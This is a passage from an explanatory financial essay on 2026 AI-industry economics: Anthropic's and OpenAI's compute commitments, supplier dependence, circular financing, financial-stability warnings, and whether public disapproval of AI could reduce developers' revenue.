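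iRobot wants to be among the market leaders again within two years, according to naTemat.pl's *Nowa era iRobot*. That will be difficult because it was outside the worldwide top five in the second quarter of 2026 and its strongest markets, the United States and Japan, are shrinking. Shipments of robot vacuums fell in both countries in the first nine months of the year, but rose by 53% in Western Europe, where iRobot was weaker. Growth in home cleaning robots of all kinds also slowed to 2.9% in the third quarter, and IDC expects smaller brands to leave the market.

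Picea can do well from the purchase even if iRobot never regains its old position, because it earns money from building Roombas as well as selling them, and it no longer risks losing iRobot's orders to another factory. But iRobot is now a private company that does not publish accounts, so outsiders cannot see whether it makes a profit.

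## Who owes money to whom in the AI industry

Picea could take over iRobot because it had acquired nearly all of iRobot's debt. In the AI industry, payment commitments run along a supply chain. AI developers sell to the public and to businesses, cloud providers rent computers to the developers, and chip makers and power companies supply the cloud providers. Several of these companies have signed longer contracts with their suppliers than with their customers.

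Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, has documented its contracts in unusual detail. Its *Form S-1* (2026), the document an American company files before it first sells shares to the public, dates from October 26. The company amended it on November 2 and November 10, and its shares began trading on November 19.

### Customers who can leave

Anthropic took in $16.96 billion from July to September 2026, up from $11.56 billion in the previous quarter and $1.38 billion a year earlier, Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of the year came from businesses that pay by usage, according to Kahn (2026) in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. Many of them can cut their use or end the contract with little or no notice.

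At the end of June, Anthropic's customers had committed to only about $10.8 billion of future purchases, less than the company sold in that quarter. Anthropic now offers businesses lower prices if they promise to spend a minimum amount over several years. These deals move some of the risk of falling demand from Anthropic to its customers.

In the third quarter, Anthropic had costs of $1.03 for every dollar of revenue. About 58 cents went to computing capacity, 12 cents was a non-cash charge for matching donations, and the remaining 33 cents covered other costs, including staff.

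About 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through cloud providers' online marketplaces, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Names Seven Buyers for Conditional $26 Billion Placement* (2026). When a business buys Claude through Amazon, for example, Amazon earns a fee on the sale, and Anthropic may then spend much of the rest renting computers from Amazon.

### What Anthropic has promised to pay

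Anthropic has $900.9 billion of purchase and lease obligations, nearly all for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), which cites the November 10 amendment. That is about 13 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. Earlier reports gave much lower totals because Anthropic had left the figure blank in October and reporters added up the contracts themselves. Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026) put the total at up to $567 billion, and Kahn put it at up to $750 billion.

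Some of the contracts are much easier for Anthropic to get out of than others. The table uses the terms in the October filing and the November 2 amendment, as reported in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) and *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026).

| Supplier | Amount | Period | When Anthropic can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Only if Google seriously breaks the contract and does not put it right |
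| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only if Amazon does the same |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to mid-2033 | If Microsoft does the same, or for any capacity it fails to deliver |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | On 90 days' notice from either side, after first periods that end in January and March 2027 |

The first three are minimum sums that Anthropic must pay whether or not it uses the capacity. If it had spent only $100 billion with Google by July 2033, it would still owe roughly the other $21.3 billion, subject to some adjustments. The three minimums total $276.2 billion. Much of the rest is rent, because Anthropic has begun to lease chips in data centres that other companies find, power and run for it. Forlini put that rent at $125.2 billion over five years.

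Anthropic also expects to pay $125 billion to $150 billion for more of Google's chips between 2028 and 2031. It left this out of its table of obligations because the amount depends on delivery, prices and other conditions. Including it would bring the total to more than $1 trillion.

A large part of the $900.9 billion is less firm than the cloud minimums. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) estimates that about $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion Anthropic reported on November 2 came from contracts that someone could still end or that depended on a condition, such as a supplier finding the money to build. The other $682 billion or so had no such conditions. Some $34.9 billion of Anthropic's deal with Lambda, a small cloud provider, no longer applies if Lambda cannot lease the building. Nearly all of the $213.8 billion falls due after September 2027, so Anthropic's payments over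 the next year would fall little even if those contracts ended.

### Whether Anthropic can pay

Anthropic must pay its suppliers $70.7 billion in the 12 months from September 30, 2026, slightly more than its annual revenue of about $68 billion at the third quarter's rate. It expects these obligations to total $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, which implies an average of about $117 billion a year from October 2027. Anthropic can therefore pay its suppliers out of sales only if sales keep growing, and the company acknowledged in its filing that it must expand revenue rapidly to do so.

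Anthropic has a large reserve in the meantime. On September 30 it held $95.6 billion in cash and $36.3 billion in short-term investments, and it could borrow another $14.8 billion from its banks. In November it raised about $91.6 billion from the public share sale and about $26.0 billion from a separate sale to suppliers (Anthropic 2026). The cash, investments and share sales total about $250 billion, three and a half times the first year's obligations, before fees and whatever Anthropic has spent since September.

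Little of Anthropic's reserve came from profit. The company had raised about $141 billion in total and still had about $131 billion of it, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Its cash flow in the first half of 2026 was positive, at $3.9 billion, but it reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the same period. Nearly all of that loss came from notes that Amazon can exchange for shares. As Anthropic's value rose, so did the value of the shares it might have to hand over, and accounting rules treat that increase as a loss even though no cash left the company.

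Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said at a conference in December 2025 that the company has to order computing capacity years before it knows how many customers will want it. He said it could lose customers if it ordered too little and might be unable to pay if it ordered too much. Anthropic therefore planned around a growth forecast near the 10th percentile, one it expected to beat nine times out of ten. Outsiders cannot check how Anthropic made that forecast, and the company has signed most of its obligations since the conference.

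Flexible compute contracts cost more than long-term ones. In the third quarter, Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments, at a much higher price than under its multi-year contracts. This was a main reason it made an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million the quarter before. Anthropic did not name the seller, but SpaceX, which bought Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February 2026, reported $5.03 billion of revenue that quarter from an unnamed "Customer B", which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic. The similar sums suggest that this is mostly the same money, but neither company has confirmed it.

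In June, Anthropic's compute contract with SpaceX was worth $1.25 billion a month, and either side could have ended it by early November. By October, the price had risen to about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, and neither side could give notice before January 2027, according to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). Anthropic plans to replace short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity as its own leased data centres open, so this is probably the first contract it would end.

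### OpenAI's commitments

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, is privately held, so the public knows its obligations mainly from announcements and its partners' financial statements. In November 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, put its commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. They included about $300 billion to the software and cloud company Oracle and $250 billion to Microsoft. Three months later, OpenAI was telling investors that it expected to spend about $600 billion on computing power by 2030.

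The $1.4 trillion and $600 billion figures cover different periods, but the gap is so wide that some of the $1.4 trillion must have been plans that OpenAI could delay or drop. The $600 billion is fairer to compare with Anthropic's $451.6 billion. Both companies may sign more contracts, which would raise these totals.

OpenAI had revenue of about $13 billion in 2025 and used up about $8 billion of cash, and its accounting losses were larger than that. Microsoft owned more than a quarter of the company and reported that its stake reduced its profit by $3.1 billion in the third quarter of 2025, which implies that OpenAI lost around $10 billion in those three months. OpenAI's sales have grown so fast since then that the 2025 figures are a poor guide to its position now.

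Like Anthropic, OpenAI has covered the gap with money from investors, some of whom are also its suppliers. In February 2026 it announced $110 billion of new funding. Amazon promised $50 billion, part of it subject to conditions, and the chip maker Nvidia and the Japanese investment company SoftBank promised $30 billion each. OpenAI also agreed to spend another $100 billion with Amazon's cloud business over eight years.

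In December 2026 OpenAI was seeking a private valuation of $1.25 trillion, down from an earlier target, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). Anthropic's share sale valued it at about $1.5 trillion. At the lower target, OpenAI could still raise $100 billion by selling only about 8% of the company.

### How much each supplier depends on a developer

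A $110 billion contract matters much less to Amazon than a smaller one does to a young cloud company. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), which compares Anthropic's filing with those of its suppliers, divides each contract's yearly value by the supplier's revenue.

| Supplier | Main business | Anthropic's yearly commitment compared with the supplier's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Online shopping and cloud computing | 1.5% |
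| Microsoft | Software and cloud computing | 2.1% |
| Alphabet (Google) | Advertising and cloud computing | 4.1% |
| Akamai | Delivering and protecting websites | 39% |
| Broadcom | Chips and business software | 39% |
| SpaceX | Rockets, satellite internet and AI | 63% |
| Nscale | Renting out AI computers | About 23 times |

Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet are diversified firms, and any of them could lose Anthropic's payments without much effect on current revenue. Nscale, a British company founded in 2024, is close to a pure-play firm. Its contract with Anthropic is so much larger than its present business that it must raise money to build what it has sold, and it has promised only its best efforts to raise it. Broadcom and SpaceX fall in between, because both have other profitable products but Anthropic's contracts are large enough that losing them could badly hurt their results. SpaceX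 could also lose most of this revenue within a few months of either side giving notice.

Current revenue understates how much the big cloud providers depend on AI developers, because the providers base their building plans on future orders. Amazon's cloud business had a backlog (signed contracts for work it has not yet done) of about $578 billion at the end of September, and Anthropic's minimum commitment is about 19% of that. OpenAI had promised Amazon $138 billion by February, so the two developers may account for about two fifths of the backlog. Microsoft reported in January 2026 that OpenAI made up about 45% of its $625 billion backlog. OpenAI's contract was more than half of Oracle's $523 billion backlog in late 2025.

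Like any binding order, these contracts protect a supplier only if it delivers and the customer can still pay. Microsoft told investors in October that some of the chip capacity it rents from others was running late, and Anthropic can cancel any part of its Microsoft contract that Microsoft never delivers.

### The cloud providers' spending and borrowing

A cloud provider pays for a data centre before collecting any rent from it. At the start of 2026, Amazon planned to spend about $200 billion on equipment and buildings that year, and Alphabet up to $185 billion. Amazon's spending is the main reason for its $42 billion cash shortfall in the year to September. Amazon had also signed leases worth about $165 billion that had yet to begin.

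Amazon has chosen to spend this much and could stop ordering. Its shops and older cloud services would keep earning money, though it would still owe rent on the leases. It is also protected because the computers it bought to run Claude can run other customers' work, if there are enough other customers.

Oracle also has a profitable software business, but it has taken on an AI contract much larger than that business can pay for. In February 2026 it announced it would raise $45 billion to $50 billion that year from lenders and shareholders to build data centres.

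CoreWeave is an American company whose only business is renting out Nvidia chips. It had revenue of about $5.1 billion in 2025 and planned to invest $30 billion to $35 billion in 2026, mostly with borrowed money. It borrows against signed contracts, so its lenders rely on customers such as OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta as much as on CoreWeave itself. CoreWeave was not profitable in 2025, but its profits matter less to lenders than its customers' ability to pay.

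Musk wrote on October 25, 2026 that lenders had almost entirely stopped funding companies without substantial revenue outside AI data centres, and predicted that many of the 200 or more small cloud companies would fail or merge. SpaceX competes with those companies, so Musk has an interest in the claim, but Anthropic added a similar warning to its filing a week later. Some of Anthropic's providers depend on outside loans to buy chips, and if the loans become scarce or expensive, the computing capacity may cost more, arrive late or not arrive at all.

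### Nvidia, the chip factories and the power companies

Most of the chips in these data centres come from Nvidia. In March 2026 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said he expected at least $1 trillion of orders for its two newest families of chips through 2027. Nvidia has long warned investors that many customers buy through purchase orders, which they can generally cancel, change or delay with little notice and no penalty. The $1 trillion is therefore closer to a forecast than to Anthropic's minimums, though customers who are short of chips have little reason to cancel.

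Nvidia's own promises are firmer. It designs chips and pays others to make them, so it must reserve factory space and memory chips well ahead. Its commitments for supply and capacity came to about $95 billion in January 2026, nearly double the total three months before. The $95 billion was less than half a year's revenue, and the company was generating cash quickly.

Cisco was in a similar position in 2000, when its customers could stop ordering but it had already agreed to buy parts. Nvidia faced a smaller version of this problem in the spring of 2025, when the US government restricted sales of its H20 chip to China. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for inventory and purchase commitments it no longer needed. It absorbed the loss easily, but a fall in orders from its largest customers would cause the same kind of loss on a larger scale.

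Nvidia's main manufacturer, the Taiwanese company TSMC, planned to spend $52 billion to $56 billion on plants and equipment in 2026. A new chip factory takes years to build and costs almost as much to own when half empty, so TSMC risks being left with underused factories even if customers commit to a year of orders. It also makes chips for phones, cars and computers, but these would only partly fill the most advanced AI production lines. Memory makers have fewer other uses for their capacity. The American memory maker Micron lost $5.8 billion in its 2023 financial year, when demand from phone and computer makers fell and memory prices collapsed.

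Electricity companies build power lines and stations that last for decades, longer than any of the AI contracts, and some now ask data centres for minimum payments too. In 2025 Ohio's utility regulator ruled that new large data centres served by the utility AEP Ohio must pay for at least 85% of the power they sign up for, even if they use less, for up to 12 years. The rule moves the cost of unused power lines from other customers to the data centre's owner. If the owner goes bankrupt, the utility's other customers may still pay part of that cost.

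| Who pays | Who receives | How firm the promise is |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses and subscribers | AI developers | Most can leave with little or no notice |
| AI developers | Large cloud providers | Minimum sums over 7 to 10 years |
| Cloud providers | Nvidia | Often purchase orders that they can change or cancel |
| Nvidia | TSMC, memory makers and other suppliers | Commitments made before Nvidia sells the chips |
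| Data-centre owners | Power companies | Varies; some must pay for most of the power they reserve |

### Suppliers that finance their customers

Some of the money AI developers pay their suppliers came from those suppliers. This is vendor financing, which in 2000 mostly meant loans to new phone companies. In the AI industry, people usually call it circular financing.

The closest arrangement to those loans is between Anthropic and Broadcom, which helps design and supply Google's AI chips. An Anthropic subsidiary leases chips from Broadcom and owes rent every quarter. Under an agreement that took effect in March 2026, Anthropic can pay up to $42 billion of that rent with notes, which are promises to pay later, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). Anthropic receives no cash under the agreement. The notes carry 9% interest a year,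 or 13% if Anthropic issues them during a breach of the agreement. Interest is added to the debt each quarter, so $1 billion of notes would grow to about $1.56 billion after five years, and Broadcom would have collected no money for that rent in the meantime.

Outside lenders may hold part of the same risk. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* described a debt deal of about $36 billion that the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone were arranging in June 2026. A company set up for the purpose would borrow the money, buy Google's chips and lease them to Anthropic. Broadcom would support the safer layers of the debt if the chips were worth less than expected when the leases ended. It was unclear at the time whether the deal had closed. Lenders would depend first on Anthropic's rent, then on the price of used chips, and then, for the safer layers, on Broadcom.

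Suppliers also finance developers by buying their shares. On the day its public share sale closed, Anthropic sold $26.0 billion of non-voting shares at the public price of $83 to Nvidia, Broadcom, Google, Microsoft, the chip designer AMD, Micron, and TSMC's investment arm. Anthropic rents computers from Google and Microsoft and leases chips from Broadcom. Nvidia, AMD, Micron and TSMC earn money indirectly, when those companies or others buy chips and memory to serve Anthropic. The $26.0 billion is more than a third of what Anthropic must pay on its contracts in the year from September 30. Some of it was not a new commitment, because Google's purchase counted towards money it had already promised.

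As a simplified example of what a supplier gains and risks, suppose a chip maker buys $10 billion of a developer's shares, and the developer spends that money on chips that cost $4 billion to make.

| | Developer does well and its shares double | Developer fails |
|---|---|---|
| Paid for the shares | −$10 billion | −$10 billion |
| Received for the chips | +$10 billion | +$10 billion |
| Cost of making the chips | −$4 billion | −$4 billion |
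| Value of the shares | +$20 billion | $0 |
| Overall result | +$16 billion | −$4 billion |

In effect, the supplier has swapped chips that cost it $4 billion for shares. As with a loan to a customer, it first records a profit on the sale, here $6 billion, and if the customer fails, the supplier also loses future orders. A loan would have given the supplier a claim ahead of shareholders, but the developer never has to repay money it raised by selling shares, so this financing cannot push it into default.

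The key question is whether an AI developer could pay its suppliers without their help. In the first nine months of 2026, customers paid Anthropic $33.2 billion, and it spent about $19 billion on compute. By this test, Anthropic is much better placed to pay than many of the phone companies that Lucent lent to, which had hardly any customers. Some of Anthropic's customers are also its suppliers, since Google, Amazon and Microsoft use its models in their own products, but that use is only part of the sales through their marketplaces. Suppliers' money matters more for the much larger bills due later.

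A sharp fall in Anthropic's sales could also delay some of that help just when the company needed it. Google has agreed to provide up to $20 billion more through 2030, minus up to $10 billion for shares it bought alongside the public sale, but it can delay some of the money if Anthropic misses revenue targets. Amazon has promised up to $15 billion more, in steps of $5 billion, as Anthropic reaches set amounts of computing capacity.

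The same suppliers already have large paper gains to lose. Amazon valued its stake in Anthropic at $238.7 billion on September 30, more than twice what Anthropic has agreed to spend with it. The figure is an estimate, since Amazon's and Anthropic's valuations of the same notes on the same day differed by $15.7 billion. If Anthropic's shares fell, Amazon would report a lower value for its stake but would still collect rent as long as Anthropic could pay.

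### The Bank of England's warning

In late November 2026 the Bank of England warned that borrowing for AI was adding to risks in the global financial system, as Reuters reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*. The largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026. In its Financial Stability Report, the Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and judged that this made trouble in one area more likely to spread to others. It also thought share prices still looked "stretched" on some measures, despite recent falls, because they depended on AI companies delivering the profits investors expected.

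Anthropic's contracts illustrate the Bank's point about spreading. If Anthropic stopped paying its rent, the loss could reach the lenders that financed the chips, Broadcom through its notes and guarantees, and the suppliers that own shares in Anthropic. Outsiders would find it hard to estimate the total loss beforehand. Cape Fear Advisors found 18 relationships between Anthropic and its suppliers, investors and hosts, but both sides named each other in their filings in only four of them.

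The Bank's concern covers two different kinds of borrower. Amazon or Alphabet can repay a bond from shopping, advertising and older cloud services even if an AI data centre stands empty. Lenders to CoreWeave, Nscale or a company set up to own chips have little to rely on apart from the AI contracts. The $300 billion of bonds comes from the first group, so the size of that borrowing alone is a poor guide to how much lenders would lose.

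## How a fall in public enthusiasm would reach AI revenue

Lenders and suppliers to AI data centres are paid as long as AI developers keep selling. For most of 2026 those sales grew very fast even though Americans' opinion of AI got worse. A fall in enthusiasm could still hurt developers if consumers cancel subscriptions, businesses spend less, voters and governments restrict AI, or investors withdraw. All four happened to some extent in 2026.

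### Opinion and use in 2026

Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five random-sample surveys. In all five, more Americans viewed AI negatively than positively. The table shows three of the surveys.

| Survey | Month in 2026 | Negative answer | Positive answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac | March | 55% expected AI to do more harm than good | 34% expected more good |
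| Pew | June | 52% were more concerned than excited | 9% were more excited |
| Ipsos, for ABC News and the Washington Post | October | 57% called AI bad for society | 42% called it good |

The polls in the table asked different questions, so they do not show a trend. Pew's 9% is low partly because Pew offered a middle answer, which 37% chose. Questions that one pollster has repeated are better evidence of a trend. *Americans’ Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026* (Park, 2026) reports on a survey of 5,273 adults in October. More of them than before thought AI was moving too fast, and many more expected it to harm schools and the environment over the next 20 years. Young adults drove the rise in worries about schools and the environment.

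Answers to Pew's broader question have hardly changed in three years. In August 2023, 52% of respondents were already more concerned than excited about AI. ChatGPT had about 100 million weekly users that November. It now has about 1.2 billion, most of whom pay nothing, according to *When the growth story becomes a revenue story (OpenAI)* (Neely, 2026).

Most of those users live outside the United States, so the comparison is rough, but Americans are also using AI more. *Americans Have Turned Against AI in Incredible Numbers* (Landymore, 2026) described a Pew survey in which people were overwhelmingly negative about AI while using it more than ever. Quinnipiac reported the same in March.

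Consumers also paid more. OpenAI's consumer revenue rose 20% in July alone. Anthropic's subscriptions brought in about $3.2 billion in the first half of the year and roughly $3.7 billion in the next three months, if Kahn and *Anthropic*, a profile by the research firm Sacra, classify its sales the same way. Some of those subscribers are businesses, so not all of this revenue came from consumers.

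So approval and use moved in opposite directions. One reason is that many people use AI because of their jobs. More than 60% of American users say they use it for work, according to MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*. Another reason is that people often object to AI because of its effects on society, not because it fails to help them. In a September poll reported in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, respondents were hopeful about scientific advances and worried about jobs, and wanted AI development to slow down but not stop. Someone with those views has no reason to cancel a subscription but may well vote against a data centre.

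### Who pays OpenAI and Anthropic

At the start of 2026, OpenAI got about 60% of its revenue from consumers and 40% from businesses. According to IT之家's *7月环比增32%，弗莱尔称OpenAI企业业务收入已超消费者业务* (2026), which relays a CNBC report, finance chief Sarah Friar told shareholders that businesses were bringing in more than half by August. OpenAI had not expected business revenue to match consumer revenue until the end of the year.

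Anthropic depends far less on consumers, because subscriptions brought in 21% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. MediaPost reported a forecast that 5.4% of American internet users would use Claude in 2026, compared with 36.6% for ChatGPT and 27.4% for Google's Gemini.

The next table uses those shares to compare two hypothetical shocks. The figure for OpenAI's revenue comes from Blake (2026), *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B*.

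| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, July–September 2026 | About $10 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Share from consumers | Just under half | At most 21% |
| Revenue lost if consumers spend 30% less | About 15% | At most 6% |
| Revenue lost if businesses spend 30% less | About 15% | About 24% |

A fall in consumer enthusiasm would therefore hurt OpenAI more than twice as much. Much of the fall might not affect revenue, because most ChatGPT users are on the free version. When one of them leaves, OpenAI saves the cost of answering their questions and loses only the revenue from the ads it has begun to show free users and the chance that they would have paid later. Heavy use of Amazon's Echo speakers likewise brought in little money.

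In December OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told staff that the company's main goal was now "time-discounted revenue", meaning money earned soon counts for more than money earned later. Neely reported that the number of ChatGPT users is no longer the most important measure. As OpenAI builds more for customers who can pay, its exposure to a fall in public enthusiasm will become more like Anthropic's.

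Anthropic's greater risk is its reliance on large customers. *Anthropic招股书，全招了* (程, 2026) cites a Reuters report that two unnamed customers each made up 12% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, or about $550 million each. Investors have guessed that they are the coding tools Cursor and GitHub Copilot, which both also offer rival models.

The concentration has eased since then. No customer exceeded 10% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and the five largest made up about 25%, according to Sacra. In the third quarter they made up 21%. But about 11,900 customers, each spending at least $100,000 a year, still accounted for 74% of the past year's revenue. The other 40 million or so customers paid an average of about $230. Anthropic could therefore lose more revenue if a few hundred large customers cut their spending than if millions of subscribers cancelled.

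### Consumers cancel

In February 2026 the Dutch historian Rutger Bregman urged people to boycott ChatGPT. He objected to Brockman's $25 million donation to a political fund supporting Donald Trump, to OpenAI's work for the Pentagon, and to its spending against politicians who want to regulate AI. Bregman compared the campaign to the Montgomery bus boycott of 1955, which he argued succeeded because it targeted one company in one city. He also thought OpenAI was fragile because it was losing money and people could switch to another chatbot in seconds.

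The campaign's website soon listed more than 1.2 million supporters. People could join by ticking any of several boxes, only one of which said they had cancelled a subscription. Even if all 1.2 million had cancelled a $20-a-month subscription, OpenAI would have lost about $290 million a year, less than 1% of its current annualized revenue. Montgomery's boycotters had far more power over the bus company, since Black passengers made up about three quarters of its riders, but segregation on the buses still ended only after a Supreme Court ruling.

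The clearest measured effect came at the end of February, when OpenAI agreed to let the Pentagon use its models on classified networks. Sensor Tower, which tracks mobile apps, estimated that American uninstalls of ChatGPT rose 295% in a day. Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store that weekend. News of the deal probably caused more of the uninstalls than Bregman did, and ChatGPT still grew, passing a billion weekly users by August.

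Bregman also noted that ChatGPT's market share had dropped from 69% to 45% in a year, but most of that drop came before the boycott and is better explained by competition. *OpenAI企业收入过半，2027年将做好上市准备* (吕, 2026) reports that Brockman called the first half of 2026 quite difficult, and attributes the difficulty to OpenAI trailing Anthropic among business customers.

A boycott of one developer mostly moves money to another. People who left ChatGPT for Claude still paid for AI, and chip makers still sold chips. Consumers would reduce the industry's revenue only if they gave up chatbots altogether, and the 2026 figures show no sign of that.

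### Businesses spend less

Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (June 2026) described American companies as suffering from "sticker shock" over AI. The consultancy Bain had surveyed nearly 1,000 companies and concluded that after they invested in AI, "the value didn't arrive". OpenAI's Sam Altman called concern about costs "the most fair criticism of AI so far".

Such complaints should hurt Anthropic first, because a customer that pays by usage can halve its bill without cancelling anything. Anthropic's growth did slow, from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, and *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reported the slowdown along with the operating loss. But 47% in three months is still very fast growth, and existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier.

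Price cuts and the products themselves are also better explanations than sticker shock. Anthropic estimated that its price cuts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. Without them, sales would have risen by about 52%. Mowshowitz blames the rest mainly on the products. Users disliked several versions of Claude Opus, the terms for Anthropic's Fable model let the company keep customers' data, and OpenAI's Astra model was impressive.

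Business customers change suppliers quickly when a better model appears. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from models no more than six months old (Azhar, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts*). Spellbook, which makes software for reviewing contracts, moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product, according to Sacra. Changes like these can cost one developer a great deal, but the money stays in the industry.

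Public opinion would matter here only if companies concluded that using AI was bad for their reputation or their staff. That might happen in businesses that sell to the public, such as games or publishing, where customers have complained about AI-made pictures and text. It is less likely in programming, where customers seldom know or care whether AI wrote the code. The complaints in the Bain survey were about value for money, which better and cheaper models can improve.

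If customers cut back, Anthropic's revenue would soon fall, because at the end of September customers' commitments covered only about two and a half months of sales.

### Voters and governments restrict AI

On November 3, 2026, Americans in ten states voted on 41 local measures on data centres. Creative Bloq's *AI backlash* reported that they passed 27 that restrict construction and rejected all 13 that would have helped projects go ahead. Candidates who had promised to pause construction won the governor's races in Texas, Ohio and Georgia. In an NBC exit poll, 76% of voters said they would oppose a data centre in their own community.

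In an October poll, about two thirds of Americans had already said they opposed building new data centres anywhere in the country, according to Political Wire's *Most Americans Say AI Is Bad for Society* (2026). Voters can oppose a data centre in their own state without giving anything up, because ChatGPT works just as well if the computers are in another state. For people who disapprove of AI, voting against a data centre is therefore much easier than cancelling a subscription.

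No developer lost a customer because of these votes. They make new capacity slower and more expensive to build, so they would affect revenue later, if a developer had to ration its models or raise its prices. A shortage can be expensive, as Anthropic found when it bought short-term computing in the third quarter. Because developers can build in places that want the tax revenue, a few dozen local measures will not stop them, though similar laws in large states might.

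Governments can also act against the models themselves. In late February 2026 the Trump administration told federal agencies to stop using Claude, after Anthropic refused to drop its limits on using it for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic's revenue still more than doubled in the next quarter. Federal agencies were a small part of its sales, and the dispute won the company admirers among consumers.

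A law that applied to every customer would be more serious. Democrats, who take control of Congress in January, are planning a large number of AI bills. Stricter enforcement of existing rules would also reduce revenue. Anthropic estimated that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms brought in 5% to 7% of its revenue, roughly $2 billion, in the first nine months of the year. It would lose that revenue if it removed them all.

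### Investors withdraw

*AI's four colliding crises* (Pandey, 2026), an Axios report published on November 14, described a collapse of trust in the industry. Besides the votes on data centres, it cited a run of safety scares, beginning with the disclosure in July that OpenAI had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. It also cited investors' doubts about whether the industry's spending would pay off, and Jensen Huang's resignation from Nvidia after press reports about his personal conduct.

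Nvidia's shares had dropped nearly 25% since the first of those reports in late October. The drop is a poor measure of enthusiasm for AI because much of it reflected worry about the company's leadership. Nvidia reinstated Huang on November 23, according to NPR. The company did not need to sell shares, so the drop cost its shareholders money but did not leave it short of cash.

Anthropic did need to sell shares, and it went to investors four days after Pandey's report. Its bankers had planned to charge $70 to $78 a share, but demand was strong enough for Anthropic to charge $83, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026). The banks then bought all 147 million extra shares they had an option on, bringing the public offering to 1.127 billion shares, according to Anthropic.

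Investors had nevertheless lowered their expectations. Pandey put Anthropic's likely valuation about $600 billion below what they had imagined some months before. The planned price range implied a value of roughly $1.3 trillion to $1.4 trillion, so they had probably hoped for close to $2 trillion earlier. The final valuation of $1.5 trillion (also reported in Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*) recovered only a small part of the difference, but it was 55% more than the company had been worth in May.

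Because trust collapsed, Anthropic's shares sold for less than its backers had hoped, but the company still raised all the money it asked for. In 2000, by contrast, companies like Pets.com could not sell shares at any useful price.

OpenAI may have a harder time. It was seeking a valuation of about $1.4 trillion in early November and $1.25 trillion a month later. Its annualized sales stayed at about $50 billion through November, nearly 20% below its target, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Neely. Of that autumn's figures, this shortfall looks most like public distrust reducing revenue. But OpenAI was also competing with new models from Anthropic and Google, and it has not published how much of the shortfall came from consumers. Two months is also too short to distinguish a change in public mood from an ordinary pause after a quarter in which sales rose by half.

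OpenAI plans to sell shares to the public in 2027. A shortfall that persisted until then would matter more to investors than opinion polls.

### Whether moral stigma could slow AI

Some people who want AI development to slow down argue that public disapproval could slow it even if customers stay. They think that once enough people see a technology as evil, and not just annoying, those who build and fund it come under pressure from the people around them. Job losses, violent crimes or sexual uses of AI could cause such a change in opinion. Researchers used to being admired might move to other software jobs if their families and friends thought their work shameful. Investment funds that already avoid tobacco and weapons might avoid AI too, and politicians would find it easy to vote for restrictions.

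People who doubt this argue that stigma rarely stops a product people find useful. Many parents and politicians condemned video games and parts of the internet, but both grew anyway. Stigma has worked better against human cloning, but few people stood to gain from cloning, and a laboratory can easily abandon it. AI is useful in almost every industry, and a country that gave it up would worry about countries that kept it.

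Pandey compares AI's loss of trust with that of the social media companies, which supports those who doubt that losing trust would reduce revenue. In March 2018 the public learned that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users. A campaign to delete Facebook followed, but Facebook's daily users rose from 1.40 billion to 1.52 billion over the year and its revenue rose by 37%.

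Tobacco is a better example for the other side. About 42% of American adults smoked in 1965, shortly after the government's first official warning that smoking caused cancer, and under 12% did in 2021. But cigarette companies stayed profitable throughout the decline, which took more than half a century and required taxes, lawsuits and bans on smoking in public places as well as disapproval.

In 2026, stigma against AI had its clearest effect on voters. Investors paid more than the planned price for Anthropic's shares, so there is little sign yet that they consider AI shameful to own. The argument that stigma could reduce AI revenue does not depend on consumers cancelling their subscriptions, and its supporters can fairly say that broader restrictions often begin with local votes. Any effect on the developers' revenue would probably take years.

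People would also give up more by rejecting AI than they did by rejecting 3D television. Owners of 3D sets lost almost nothing when they stopped using the glasses, and the picture they had disliked in 2010 was much the same in 2016. AI models are useful, and they improve within months. The best ones often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and Sacra reports that the accounting firm PwC used Claude to cut one insurance underwriting process from ten weeks to ten days. A person can easily cancel a $20 subscription, but an insurer that went back to the ten-week process would have to hire people or write fewer policies while its competitors kept the faster one.

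## AI developers or their suppliers: who would bear the loss

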